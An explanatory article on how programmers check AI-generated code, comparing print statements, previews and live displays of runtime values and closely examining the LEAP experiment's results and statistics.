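# Inspecting what AI-generated code does when it runs: print statements, previews and side-by-side comparison

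## What is validation of generated code?

An AI coding assistant is software that writes code when a person describes a task in ordinary language or starts typing a program. GitHub released Copilot, an early and widely used assistant, in June 2021. It shows its proposed code in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write code in conversation, and coding agents also run and revise their code. A *suggestion* is one piece of code that an assistant offers, anywhere from half a line to a whole program. Some assistants offer several suggestions for the same request.

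Some AI suggestions are wrong in ways that are hard to see, so programmers have to validate them. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines *validation* as deciding whether the code matches the programmer's intent. The earlier *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) used the word more loosely, for anything people do to become more confident that the code matches their intent. The narrower sense is better for studying interfaces, because a decision can be right or wrong, whereas people can become more confident in code that is still wrong.

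Other researchers use "evaluation", "assessment" or "verification" for much the same thing. Engineers who distinguish the terms strictly use "validation" for checking a program against its users' needs and "verification" for checking it against a written specification. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) chose "validation" for a questionnaire because people who tested drafts found it easier to understand. They switched to "evaluation" for their interviews, where they also want to hear about code quality and trust.

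### Reading the code and running it

The two basic ways to validate a suggestion are *examination*, which means reading the code and working out what it would do, and *execution*, which means running it and looking at what it does.

Suppose a researcher has four temperature readings, 12, 14, a blank and 16, and asks for code that averages them. The generated code replaces the blank with a zero and divides the total by four, which gives 10.5 instead of 14, the average of the three real readings. Someone who knows the language and reads the code carefully may spot the line that puts in the zero. Someone who runs the code has to notice that 10.5 is lower than any of the real readings, which is easy with so few. With four thousand readings and a few dozen blanks, the average would drop only slightly and look reasonable.

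A *runtime value* is the value that a variable or expression takes while the program runs. The 10.5 is a runtime value and also the program's final output. The program first computes *intermediate values*: the list 12, 14, 0, 16, then the total 42 and the count 4. Normally nobody sees these, because a program displays only what it is written to display, but the zero in the list shows the mistake much more clearly than the 10.5 does.

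A run shows how code behaves on one input, whereas a reader can in principle reason about every input at once. If the researcher had tried the code only on readings without a blank, it would have returned the right average and the fault would have gone unnoticed. Running code can also reveal a failure without revealing its cause. One programmer whom Barke and colleagues observed never finished the task, because Copilot's code had opened a file in read-only mode and the program failed when it tried to write. The programmer saw that something was wrong but could not find the line responsible, and spent a long time adding code that had nothing to do with the problem.

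### Four ways a judgement can come out

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **The code is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" come from research on AI advice in general. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people tell good advice from bad. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. With code, over-reliance puts a bug into the program without the person knowing. Under-reliance wastes correct work and can lead the person to stop using the assistant.

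An overall score can hide whether people are judging advice better or just following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four versions of an interface that gave people AI advice, which was right 75% of the time. The share of good decisions, meaning right advice followed or wrong advice overridden, rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the richest. But people had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. When three quarters of the advice is right, people who follow both right and wrong advice more often will score higher, and a person who followed all of it would have scored 75%. For code, a researcher therefore needs to know separately how often people accept right suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. The second figure, the share of wrong programs that a person judges correct, is the *false positive rate*.

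Programming also fits the table less neatly than most advice does, because people run out of time and because they edit the code they are given. Ferdowsi and colleagues count it as under-reliance when a participant reaches the time limit without working out whether any suggestion is correct. The term therefore covers correct code that a person didn't use because they could not establish that it was correct, as well as correct code they distrusted. *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023), which surveyed 410 developers in January 2023, found that 62% often changed the generated code and 44% often used it as it stood. Someone who knowingly accepts a faulty suggestion, intending to repair it, has validated it successfully.

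Besides accuracy, researchers measure how hard the checking felt, often with NASA-TLX (the Task Load Index), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. A weighted average of these six ratings gives an overall workload score. Some studies use only part of the questionnaire and compare the scales one at a time.

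### How people check code in practice

Barke and colleagues watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, work with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each. That version of the assistant is long out of date, but later surveys adopted their list of validation strategies, whose four main entries are examination, execution, static analysis and documentation. Static analysis checks code without running it. A type checker, for example, catches a program that tries to use a word as a number. One participant, writing in Rust, relied on such a tool and never ran the program. Another typed each new function into an interactive console and tried it on a toy input such as "helloworld".

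How programmers checked a suggestion depended on how well they knew what code they wanted. Those who already had the next line in mind glanced at the suggestion to see whether it contained the function names or the loop they expected, which Barke and colleagues call "pattern matching". Those who were unsure how to proceed read line by line and looked things up. The kind of output also mattered. The researchers designed one task to be especially easy to test and supplied a test case, but participants spent more time running the code in a different task, which produced a chart. The researchers guess that people find a picture easy and even exciting to check.

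The much larger and more recent *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) draws on 527 written accounts, collected in July and August 2025 from researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States and most at universities. Each respondent described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it, and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. Of the 506 accounts the team could classify, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, 19.4% reading the code and 16.2% looking at a plot. Only 2.8% mentioned unit tests, which are small automated checks that compare a function's result with an expected one, and 2.0% mentioned review by another person.

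These percentages overlap because one account can describe several checks; about 44% described two or more. Inspecting a program's output requires running the program, but the team labelled only what respondents wrote, so a scientist who reported only looking at a plot received no label for running code. The true share who ran the code must therefore be higher than 52.8%. The label also applied to people who said only that the code ran without an error message, a very weak check that the faulty code in the temperature example would pass every time.

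The choice of check depended on the task. Just over half of the accounts about making charts mentioned looking at the chart. Of the 88 accounts about fixing bugs, 57 mentioned running the code, and 31 mentioned no other check. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was correlated with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). A person's feeling of having checked something properly therefore seems to be poor evidence that they did, although O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that free-text answers are a coarse measure and may have missed a real link.

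*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates of validation when it gave 116 developers in Bangladesh a list of methods to tick. Of these developers, 73.3% said they run the code and check its output, 66.4% that they trace its logic in their heads, and 26.7% that they use unit tests. Part of the gap between that last figure and the 2.8% in O'Brien and colleagues' study must come from comparing mostly professional developers with scientists. The form of the question probably also contributes, because a list reminds people of methods they would not have thought to write down, and this one asked about habits, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about a single episode. Saying that they trace the logic does not imply much thoroughness, since only 25.0% of the same developers said they read every line before running the code.

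All of this is self-reported, and there is little evidence about the reasons behind the habits. Määttä and colleagues plan to investigate those reasons, and their paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's method before the results exist. They surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland between December 2025 and February 2026, and plan to conduct 20 to 50 interviews. For each habit an interviewee states, such as refusing to let an AI review AI-written code, they plan to ask "why?" repeatedly until they reach the underlying value or goal. They have not yet published findings.

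### The cheapest check

Checking generated code takes time and attention, so people who use an assistant to save time have a reason to check less. Much of the work on interfaces for validation rests on the hypothesis that people choose the checks that take the least effort, so making a check easier should lead people to use it more and may help them catch more errors.

The survey by Liang and colleagues fits the idea. In it, 74% of developers said they often evaluated generated code by giving it a quick look, 71% by using static analysis, 69% by running it, 64% by reading its logic in depth and 38% by consulting documentation. That order closely followed how time-consuming respondents said each method was, from least to most. But this support is weak, because the top four figures lie within ten points of one another and the answers rest on memory. People may also favour quick checks because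 they are enough for most suggestions.

It is also hard to say which check takes the least effort. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, running the code ranked far ahead of reading it. For a scientist with a short script open and the data loaded, running the script may well be less work than reading twenty lines. That would fit the hypothesis, but so would almost any ranking if we decided afterwards which check must have been easiest. A fair test has to deliberately change how much effort a check takes and measure whether people use it more or less.

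It also has to measure both how much people use a check and how well they judge code, because the first could increase without the second improving. People might run every suggestion and hardly look at the result, or run it only on inputs that happen to work. If running code is easy, they might also read it less. Developers who told Latif and colleagues that they read generated code carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (rank correlation −0.53). Conscientious people may simply give both answers, so this does not establish that reading prevents the bugs. But if reading does catch errors that a run misses, an interface that replaces reading with running could leave people worse off.

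An experiment can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to an interface with or without the easier check. The researchers give both groups suggestions whose correctness they already know, then count all four outcomes and how often people used the check. Ferdowsi and colleagues ran a small, similar experiment with 17 participants, using a display of runtime values that updates automatically.

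## How do print statements, previews and live displays show what code does?

Ferdowsi and colleagues built a Python editor called LEAP (Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs) for their experiment. When a programmer describes a function in a comment and presses Ctrl+Enter, a panel beside the code lists five suggestions. One version of LEAP has a Run button and an output panel, much like an ordinary editor, so programmers have to add print statements to see intermediate values. The other version has a live display, which shows runtime values next to the code and updates them at every edit.

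One task from the experiment brings out the differences. The program has to find the most frequent two-letter sequence in a string and, when several sequences tie, return the one that comes first in the alphabet. The string "ctagctag" contains seven overlapping pairs: ct, ta, ag, gc, ct, ta and ag. Since ct, ta and ag each occur twice, the right answer is ag. Suppose an assistant suggests lines 1 to 10 of the following program, and the programmer has written line 12 to try them out:

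```
 1  def most_common_pair(s):
 2      counts = {}
 3      for i in range(len(s) - 1):
 4          pair = s[i:i+2]
 5          counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
 6      best, best_count = "", 0
 7      for pair in counts:
 8          if counts[pair] > best_count:
 9              best, best_count = pair, counts[pair]
10      return best
11
12  most_common_pair("ctagctag")
```

Lines 2 to 5 count the pairs. Lines 6 to 9 go through the counts in the order the pairs first appeared and keep the best pair so far. Line 8 lets a later pair replace the best one only if its count is greater, so a tie goes to whichever pair came first in the string. The function returns ct, which is wrong.

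### Print statements

Running this program displays nothing, because line 12 computes the answer without showing it. The programmer has to put the call inside a print statement, which displays a value when the program reaches it: `print(most_common_pair("ctagctag"))`. The program then displays "ct". Anyone who has already worked out that the answer should be "ag" will see the fault. But someone who starts from the output and checks it against the string will find that "ct" occurs twice and no pair occurs more often, so they may well accept the code.

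To see more, the programmer has to choose an intermediate value, which means reading enough of the code to know which values exist. Then they insert a print statement in the right place, run the program again, and work out which line of the output came from which line of the code. A good choice here is to print `counts` between lines 5 and 6:

```
{'ct': 2, 'ta': 2, 'ag': 2, 'gc': 1}
```

The output now shows the three-way tie, which reveals the fault when compared with the final answer of ct. Printing `best` at the end of each pass through the second loop would have been less helpful. It displays "ct" four times, which looks reassuring and gives no hint of a tie. How much one print statement reveals therefore depends on the programmer's guess about where the trouble might be. Programmers who suspect a problem with ties will print the counts, but they are also the most likely to have found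 the fault by reading line 8.

The steps add up when there are several suggestions. Inspecting three values in each of five suggestions takes 15 print statements, and the programmer also has to put each suggestion into the program. This takes five runs if the programmer adds all three print statements before running each suggestion, but could take 15 if each result determines what to look at next. In practice, people will discard some suggestions after a glance, so these counts are closer to upper limits.

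*Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (2021) analysed 581 cycles in which developers edited a program and reran it while debugging, and found that a cycle lasted one minute on average. At that pace, checking five suggestions with print statements, one cycle each, would take about five minutes. It could take less, since adding print statements may be quicker than the average debugging edit. A faster computer would not help much, because developers spent more than half of each cycle editing.

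Print statements work in almost any language and in programs of any size, and their output contains only what the programmer asked for. They can also show something that isn't stored in any variable, such as the counts in alphabetical order. Some people who used LEAP's live display still occasionally added print statements to see variables that the display left out by default.

### Previews

Each suggestion in LEAP's panel has a Preview button that inserts the suggestion into the program and highlights the new lines. Previewing another suggestion replaces the first and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. In the example, line 12 stays below whichever suggestion is inserted, so the programmer can try all five on the same string without copying or pasting.

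Both versions of LEAP have a preview button. In the version with the Run button, a preview shows how a suggestion fits into the surrounding program, but the programmer has to run the code to see what it does. Copilot's grey text at the cursor is a similarly limited preview. It makes a suggestion easy to try or discard, but the programmer still has to work to get at intermediate values. Other tools preview the output, such as a working web page or a filled-in spreadsheet column, which can help people who do not read code.

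### Live displays

In the second version of LEAP, pressing Preview also shows the suggestion's runtime values in Projection Boxes, a display that Sorin Lerner of the University of California San Diego introduced in 2020. *Human-Centered Program Synthesis* (Ferdowsifard, 2024), a dissertation by the LEAP study's first author, explains how it works. Whenever the programmer edits the code, the editor runs the program in the background and shows a box for each line with the values of the variables at that point. The box beside a return statement also shows the value that the function returns, labelled "rv".

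According to UC San Diego's page about the project, Projection Boxes starts from a full account of what the program did and displays a selected part of it, the "projection" that gives the editor its name. The programmer can change the selection, for instance by hiding a variable that never changes. In LEAP, people moved the cursor from line to line to bring different boxes into focus.

Loops complicate this, because a line inside a loop runs many times and its variables may have a different value each time. Projection Boxes gives such a line a box with several rows, one for each time the line ran, as Ferdowsifard, Ordookhanians and colleagues (2020) explain in *Small-Step Live Programming by Example*. For line 5 of the example, the box would look roughly like this, leaving out the variables `s` and `i`:

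| # | pair | counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ct | ct: 1 |
| 1 | ta | ct: 1, ta: 1 |
| 2 | ag | ct: 1, ta: 1, ag: 1 |
| 3 | gc | ct: 1, ta: 1, ag: 1, gc: 1 |
| 4 | ct | ct: 2, ta: 1, ag: 1, gc: 1 |
| 5 | ta | ct: 2, ta: 2, ag: 1, gc: 1 |
| 6 | ag | ct: 2, ta: 2, ag: 2, gc: 1 |

The column marked "#" numbers the iterations, or passes through the loop, from zero. *LooPy* (Ferdowsifard, Barke and colleagues, 2021) describes the later tool that has this column, which the same group built on top of Projection Boxes. In that tool, a box lists only the iterations that reach its line. In the example, the box for line 9 would have a single row, iteration 0, in which `best` becomes ct. The pairs ta and ag have no rows there because they failed the test on line 8. The box shows the program's values, and a programmer can also use the missing rows to tell which path the program took.

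If a program calls the function several times with different inputs, the same box shows the rows for all the calls. A programmer could add two more test strings below line 12 and compare how the code handles all three without running anything by hand.

The live display shows the tie whether or not the programmer suspected one. Pressing the Preview button five times gives access to all the values that took 15 print statements and five runs to obtain, along with many others that the programmer didn't ask for. To interpret these values, the programmer still has to look at the right row, notice that three counts are equal, and remember that the task had a rule about ties.

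A live display also helps with repairs. Ferdowsi and colleagues describe a biologist who finds a similar fault and decides to collect the tied pairs in a list, sort it and return the first one, but cannot remember how to sort a list in Python. One of the biologist's several attempts, `l = l.sort()`, looks plausible but sets `l` to `None`, because `sort()` rearranges the existing list and returns nothing. A live display shows the `None` as soon as the line is complete, so the biologist can keep trying until `l = sorted(l)` works.

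*Investigating the Impact of Using a Live Programming Environment in a CS1 Course* (Huang, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fewer steps save time. In a first university programming course, 237 students did lab exercises in a browser-based editor with either Projection Boxes or a Run button. Students with the boxes were significantly faster on five of 19 tasks and subtasks, and significantly slower on none. The differences were clearest in two tasks that required following several variables through a loop. Students with the boxes took an average of 2.3 minutes on one, compared with 3.7 for the other group, and 4.2 minutes on the other, compared with 5.9.

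The results on the two loop tasks are hard to explain as chance, even among 19 comparisons (p < 0.001 for both). Print statements should also be most laborious in those tasks. On the other 14 tasks, the boxes made no detectable difference to speed, and students' scores on tests after the labs were the same with and without them. None of this involved code from an AI assistant. The results suggest that a live display saves time when someone needs many intermediate values, and much less when they don't.

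### How this differs from notebooks and debuggers

Programmers could inspect runtime values with a debugger long before LEAP. A debugger can pause a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and show the variables' values at that moment. A breakpoint on line 6 of the example would show the tied counts without any change to the code. But a debugger normally shows one moment at a time. To see how `best` changes in the second loop, the programmer has to step through the four iterations and remember the values from each, whereas a box lists them together. The programmer also has to restart the debugger after each edit or for each new suggestion.

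A computational notebook, such as Jupyter, divides a program into cells and shows each cell's result beneath it. If one cell contains the whole function and the next calls it, the notebook shows only the final result, "ct". A programmer can see `counts` by taking the function apart and putting the counting in its own cell, but this would take some extra effort and still wouldn't show the individual passes through the loop. Ferdowsi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limitation when they write that the biologist's way of working would not be possible in a notebook, because notebooks give easy access only to the final output of a piece of code.

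Some notebooks also update by themselves. In *Technical Dimensions of Live Feedback in Programming Systems*, Horowitz compares Jupyter, where the user has to rerun each cell by hand, with Observable, which reruns a cell when its code or a value it depends on changes. Observable waits to run edited code until the user saves the edit or clicks elsewhere. Another system, Natto, can rerun cells at every keystroke.

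Researchers disagree about how to describe such differences. *SpaceTime Programming* (2026) defines liveness as the ability to change a program while it is running and have the changes take effect immediately, an idea it traces to the programming languages Lisp and Smalltalk. Ferdowsifard starts from a scale by the computer scientist Steven Tanimoto. A debugger is at level 2, because its view comes from the program but the user has to ask for it, and Projection Boxes is at level 3, because it responds to edits automatically. Level 4 adds responses to outside events, such as a change in a file. Ferdowsifard argues that these levels are points on a continuous range of how much time and effort it takes to see the program's current state. If so, notebooks should have weaker versions of a live display's benefits.

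Horowitz prefers to separate the qualities that a single scale combines. One is granularity, or how far into the program the user can see. The introductory guide to LIVE, an annual workshop for live programming researchers, similarly distinguishes between feedback on a program's final output, on values that pass between cells, and on what happens within the code. Another quality is reactivity, or how readily the view updates after a change. A web page that refreshes whenever its author edits the code has high reactivity and low granularity, while a debugger has low reactivity and high granularity.

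This matters for LEAP because its two versions differ in both respects. The version with Projection Boxes shows intermediate values without print statements, and it also updates automatically. If people judge suggestions better with it, either feature could be responsible. An editor that recorded every intermediate value but showed them only when the user pressed Run would help separate the two. Checking five suggestions would take five more button presses than with Projection Boxes, but still no print statements. Such an editor might provide most of the benefit when people are choosing between finished suggestions, since they aren't editing much. Automatic updates would matter more for the biologist trying out ways to sort a list.

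### What a live display needs

A live display works only if the program can run. A suggestion that completes half a line, or that calls a function nobody has written yet, may produce an error message instead of values. UC San Diego's project page describes a subtler problem with unfinished loops, which produce no useful values for any test input until they are complete. Lerner's group let programmers type in made-up values for the start of one iteration to get around this. Unfinished loops should be less of a problem when people validate AI suggestions than when they write code themselves, because an assistant that offers a whole function usually offers finished loops.

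The programmer also has to supply a sample input, and a live display won't reveal a bug that the input doesn't trigger, as with the temperature readings that had no blank. Similarly, "agagct" has no tie, so the faulty code correctly returns ag and every box looks right.

Even a string with a tie can mislead. If line 8 used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", a tie would go to the pair that appeared last. The suggestion that Ferdowsi and colleagues' biologist tries first has this fault. On "ctagctag", the last of the tied pairs happens to be ag, so the wrong program would return the right answer. Someone who looked only at the output would have no reason to doubt the program, even if they knew the right answer in advance. The box for line 9 would show `best` changing from ct to ta to ag, three pairs with the same count, and a careful reader could see that the order of the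 string had decided the outcome.

A live display must also update quickly. The simplest method is to rerun the whole program after each edit, which takes negligible time for an eight-letter string, but analysing a large dataset can take seconds or days. In *The Promise of Live Programming*, McDirmid (2016) regarded the delay from recompiling and rerunning code as mostly a technical challenge. One way to reduce this delay is to recalculate only what depends on the change, as spreadsheets do. When the computation itself is slow, though, the display may lag behind the code, and the programmer may not realise that the values come from an earlier version. Huang and colleagues' editor with the Run button avoided this confusion crudely, by removing the output as soon as a student changed the program.

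A program that runs automatically must also be safe to run. Counting letters is harmless, but a program can also delete files, send messages or change a database. If an editor runs code at every keystroke, someone typing a command to delete the folder "data/old" could delete "data" before they finish typing the path. AI suggestions add another risk, because pressing Preview in an editor like LEAP runs code that the user may not have read.

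Some tools have partial safeguards against accidents when code runs automatically. LEAP can run in a web browser, which normally keeps a program away from the user's own files. Horowitz notes that the consoles in some browsers evaluate code as the user types but stop when they detect that it would change something. Natto and the notebook Hex let the user decide which cells run automatically and which wait for a command. Making a cell wait gives up some liveness where an accident could do serious damage.

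Finally, the record of the run has to be small enough to read. The box for line 5 has seven rows for an eight-letter string. For a DNA strand of ten thousand letters, it would have 9,999 rows, and only the last would show the tie. In lecture slides, LaToza (2023), who teaches software engineering at George Mason University, lists this among the main difficulties of such displays, because real programs have an enormous number of values and somebody has to decide which ones to show. The easiest remedy is to use short sample inputs that still contain the awkward cases.

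Live displays differ in how much they show. *Omnicode* (2017), an editor by Hyeonsu Kang and Philip Guo, always displays the whole history of every variable, with numbers plotted as points on a grid of charts, and lets users filter it. Lerner's display starts with a selection, which programmers can adjust. Horowitz warns that too much feedback can distract people and bury the code in irrelevant detail. Participants in Lerner's user study were not distracted by the permanent display, according to UC San Diego's summary, but they varied widely in what they wanted it to show.

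## Do live displays of values lead to better judgements?

Long before AI assistants, researchers tested whether live displays help people with code written by humans, and the results were mixed. *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* (Rein, Ramson and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments. In the oldest, Wilcox and colleagues (1997) asked 29 students from an advanced computing course to debug two spreadsheet programs. Automatic feedback made no difference to accuracy overall. Students did better with it on a program that did arithmetic, and worse on one that controlled the segments of a digital display. With feedback, they felt more confident that they understood the problems. An experiment with 57 beginners found no significant effect. Krämer and colleagues (2014) found that ten programmers introduced as many faults with automatic feedback as without it. With feedback,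 they repaired the faults sooner but took as long to finish, and all ten said it made them more confident that their code was correct.

Rein and colleagues suspected that participants in these experiments had too little practice with live tools, so they recruited 45 students who had worked for at least nine months in Squeak, an environment where programmers can inspect and change a program while it runs. They obtained enough data from 37 of them. The analysis covers four faults per student in a game of about 3,000 lines, two with the live tools and two without. The students were faster with the tools (p = 0.04), but taking away familiar tools may itself slow people down. Only two of the 148 repairs were wrong, one with the tools and one without, probably because the researchers had told students to keep working until they were confident.

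Huang and colleagues also asked the 237 students in their introductory-course experiment what they thought of the live display, which sped up some tasks but left test scores unchanged. On average, the students rated the display more helpful than the Run button in each of the three labs that compared them, and preferred it, though some complained that it cluttered the screen. The tests came after the labs, so they measured what students had learned, not how well they could judge code with the display in front of them. Even so, the students' approval is weak evidence that the display improved anything other than their speed.

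Debugging also differs from validation. Participants in a debugging experiment know that the program is wrong and have to find out why. Someone validating an AI suggestion has to decide whether anything is wrong at all, and can stop checking at any time.

### The LEAP experiment

Ferdowsi and colleagues recruited six undergraduates, nine graduate students and two professional engineers. Fifteen of the 17 used Python regularly or almost every day, but seven had never used an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned eight people to the version of LEAP with the live display and nine to the version with a Run button and a terminal-like output panel, balancing the groups for experience with Python and with AI assistants. After a short tutorial, each person used their assigned version over a video call.

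Two of the tasks came with five fixed suggestions each, so everyone judged the same code. The researchers collected these from Copilot and from LEAP, which used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the largest code-writing model available to the public at the time. One was the two-letter problem from the earlier example. None of its suggestions was correct, and four failed only on the rule about ties. The other used pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Participants had to compute statistics about the heights and weights of small, medium and large dogs, filling each gap in the data with the average for dogs of that size. Two of the five suggestions for this task were correct.

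Participants had ten minutes for each of these tasks and could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. *Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that participants could not ask for new suggestions or look anything up. These restrictions mattered because 15 of the 17 had used pandas, or the plotting library in one of the other tasks, only occasionally or never.

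In the third task, participants could ask the assistant for whatever they liked. Some had to write a program that applied a set of rules to a string, and others had to draw a chart. The researchers used these tasks mainly to observe behaviour, so the accuracy results come from the 34 attempts at the two fixed tasks.

To count failures, the researchers used video recordings to establish whether each participant thought they had succeeded, and compared that with whether the final code was right. A participant who correctly worked out that a suggestion was faulty, and then ran out of time repairing it, had still validated it successfully. These were the outcomes:

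| Task and version | Submitted correct code | Found the fault, ran out of time repairing it | Submitted wrong code without noticing | Ran out of time while still validating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter task, Run button | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Two-letter task, live display | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pandas task, Run button | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pandas task, live display | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six failures came from the group without the display. In the two-letter task, though, the display did not increase the number of correct programs, since four people in each group finished with one. Everyone with the display who had faulty code knew it was faulty, which was not true of the group without the display.

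### What went wrong without the display

The three people who accepted wrong code in the two-letter task all missed the problem with ties. P5 never ran the code. P12 and P15 each ran just one suggestion on the researchers' test string and did not notice that two pairs in it were equally common. Running a second suggestion might have alerted them, because some of the other suggestions returned a different answer. P15 also trusted a comment at the top of the chosen suggestion that wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically.

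A live display would have shown all three the tied counts, though someone who believes a reassuring comment may not bother to look.

In the pandas task, three people ran out of time before establishing whether any suggestion was right. P9 previewed and ran several suggestions without adding a print statement, so saw output only from the one that already ended with its own. P15 printed each suggestion's final result, but had to change the print statement and rerun the program every time, and eventually lost track: "I forgot which ones looked decent." P7 printed pieces of several suggestions, hoping to understand them and combine them into one solution, but this took too long.

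Participants P9 and P15 struggled to see final results, which a computational notebook can show without a print statement. The live display might therefore have had a smaller advantage over a notebook than it had over LEAP's output panel.

Ferdowsi and colleagues count all three failures as under-reliance. That is debatable, because none of the three participants had clearly rejected correct code, and P7 was trying to use parts of several suggestions. With another five minutes, some might have found a correct suggestion, so the result may be better evidence about speed than about judgement. However, a correct suggestion doesn't help someone who can't tell that it is correct, and people at work also give up on code that takes too long to check.

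### Less reading, more use of runtime values

The researchers expected that people who could see runtime values easily would spend less time reading code. They estimated reading time by how long each participant spent in the panel that lists the suggestions. In the pandas task, participants spent a median of 14.05% of the task time there with the display and 30.47% without it (p = 0.02). One participant with the display, P1, said of this task, "I didn't look too closely in the actual code." The gap in the two-letter task was smaller, 24.70% against 36.57%, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

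This measure does not count time spent reading suggestions in the editor. Pressing Preview copies a suggestion there, and people can then read it beside its runtime values. Some people with the display may have read nearly as much code as the others, but in a different part of the screen.

The open tasks showed a similar but weaker pattern. On the string task, people with the display spent a median of 6.25% of their time in the panel, compared with 15.49% for those without it, but the difference was not significant. On the chart task the two groups hardly differed, at 8.10% and 8.70%. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that the chart already showed the effect of each line, so intermediate values added little. This fits the idea that a live display helps most when runtime values are otherwise hard to obtain, but each comparison involved only eight or nine people.

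In the two-letter task, five of the eight participants with the display noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values, and the other three found the problem through their own test cases or by reading the code. The other group also had eight people, leaving out P17, who wrote the program from scratch. Five of them found the problem, but only one did so from intermediate values. The researchers would expect this difference in the use of intermediate values if the display made them easier to use, but with so few people it could be due to chance (p is about 0.12 by a test that the paper does not report).

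The display also made extra checks easy. In the pandas task, five people added small calculations of their own, such as the average of a few cells in the original table, and compared the results with the suggestion's output.

The display might have led people to read less and miss faults that only reading reveals, but all eight people who had it submitted correct code in the pandas task. That code had to work on only one table, which participants could see, so checking the output was nearly enough. The two-letter function had to work on any string. Participants in both groups seem to have understood this without being told, and spent a larger share of their time in the panel on that task (31.67% against 16.96%, p = 0.04). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who read less when the code must also handle data they haven't seen.

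### Workload

After each fixed task, participants answered five questions from NASA-TLX on a scale from 1 to 7. The earlier version of the paper gives these medians for the pandas task, where a higher number always means a heavier load:

| Pandas task | Run button | Live display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 3.5 | 0.039 |
| Hurry | 2 | 2 | not significant |
| Sense of having failed | 3 | 2 | 0.048 |
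| Effort | 4 | 2 | 0.015 |
| Frustration | 3 | 1 | 0.0004 |

The result for frustration is the clearest in the experiment. Everyone with the display rated their frustration 1 or 2, while everyone without it gave a rating between 3 and 5. Running out of time cannot explain this difference, because six of the nine people without the display finished the task correctly and were still more frustrated than anyone in the other group. The other differences are less secure. The researchers made ten comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, and a strict correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005, which only the frustration result would meet.

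In the two-letter task, the display did not significantly reduce workload on any of the five scales. People with the display felt slightly less successful, with a median of 3 on the failure scale against 2 for the others. Ferdowsi and colleagues explain this by what participants did after validating the code. All eight people with the display recognised that their code was faulty and tried to repair it, without documentation or further help from the assistant. Half of them ran out of time and knew that they had failed. Without the display, only six of the nine tried to repair their code, while the other three had accepted wrong code and believed they were finished.

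A low workload score can therefore be a sign of over-reliance, since a person who misses a bug doesn't have to fix it. Missing a bug can also shorten the time a person takes. People with the display took a median of 3 minutes and 51 seconds longer on the two-letter task, but were 10 seconds faster once the researchers excluded those who had submitted wrong code. Neither difference was significant.

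The live display may also have been less useful for repairing code than for finding the fault. It let people who had a possible fix in mind try it immediately, but it didn't help others think of one. According to the earlier version of the paper, the two-letter task required code that works on any input, so people in both groups had to reason about cases that no display could show.

### How strong is the evidence on accuracy?

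In each task of Ferdowsi and colleagues' study, three of the nine people without the live display failed, while none of the eight with it did. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206), so it does not establish their conclusion that easier access to runtime values "leads to more accurate judgments of the correctness of AI-generated code."

The figure comes from Fisher's exact test. Suppose the display made no difference, so that the same three people would have failed whichever version they used. There are 680 ways to choose three people out of 17, and random assignment makes them all equally likely. In 84 of them, all three people are in the group of nine. The test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as improbable. The only such result is all three failures falling in the group of eight, which can happen in 56 ways.

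```
All three failures among the 9 without the display:   84 / 680 = 0.124
All three failures among the 8 with the display:      56 / 680 = 0.082
p = (84 + 56) / 680                                            = 0.206
```

If the display had no effect, a split this lopsided would still turn up about one time in five, which is too often to rule out luck. The result doesn't show that the display is useless either, because an experiment this small could detect only a very large effect. Even if nobody with the display had failed a given task, five of the nine people without it would have had to fail that task to bring p below 0.05, since four failures would have given p = 0.08.

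The evidence looks stronger if we count people instead of looking at each task separately. P15 failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Five out of nine against none out of eight gives a p of about 0.03. But this analysis is post hoc, meaning it was chosen after seeing the data, and the paper does not report it. Trying several ways of counting makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance. The result also depends on treating the timeouts in the pandas task as misjudgements. Counting only the people who accepted wrong code brings the result back to three out of nine and a p of 0.206.

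Nadia Polikarpova, one of the paper's authors, has given a higher number in talks. Her slides for *co-active ai-assisted programming* (Polikarpova, 2026) report that six participants without the display misjudged their solution and none with it did. *How programmers interact with ai assistants* (Polikarpova, 2023) has the same figure, so it predates the published analysis. It probably comes from the earlier version of the paper, where Ferdowsi and colleagues measured accuracy differently. They asked participants how confident they were that their code was correct on the given input, and counted six people whose answer did not match the facts on at least one task.

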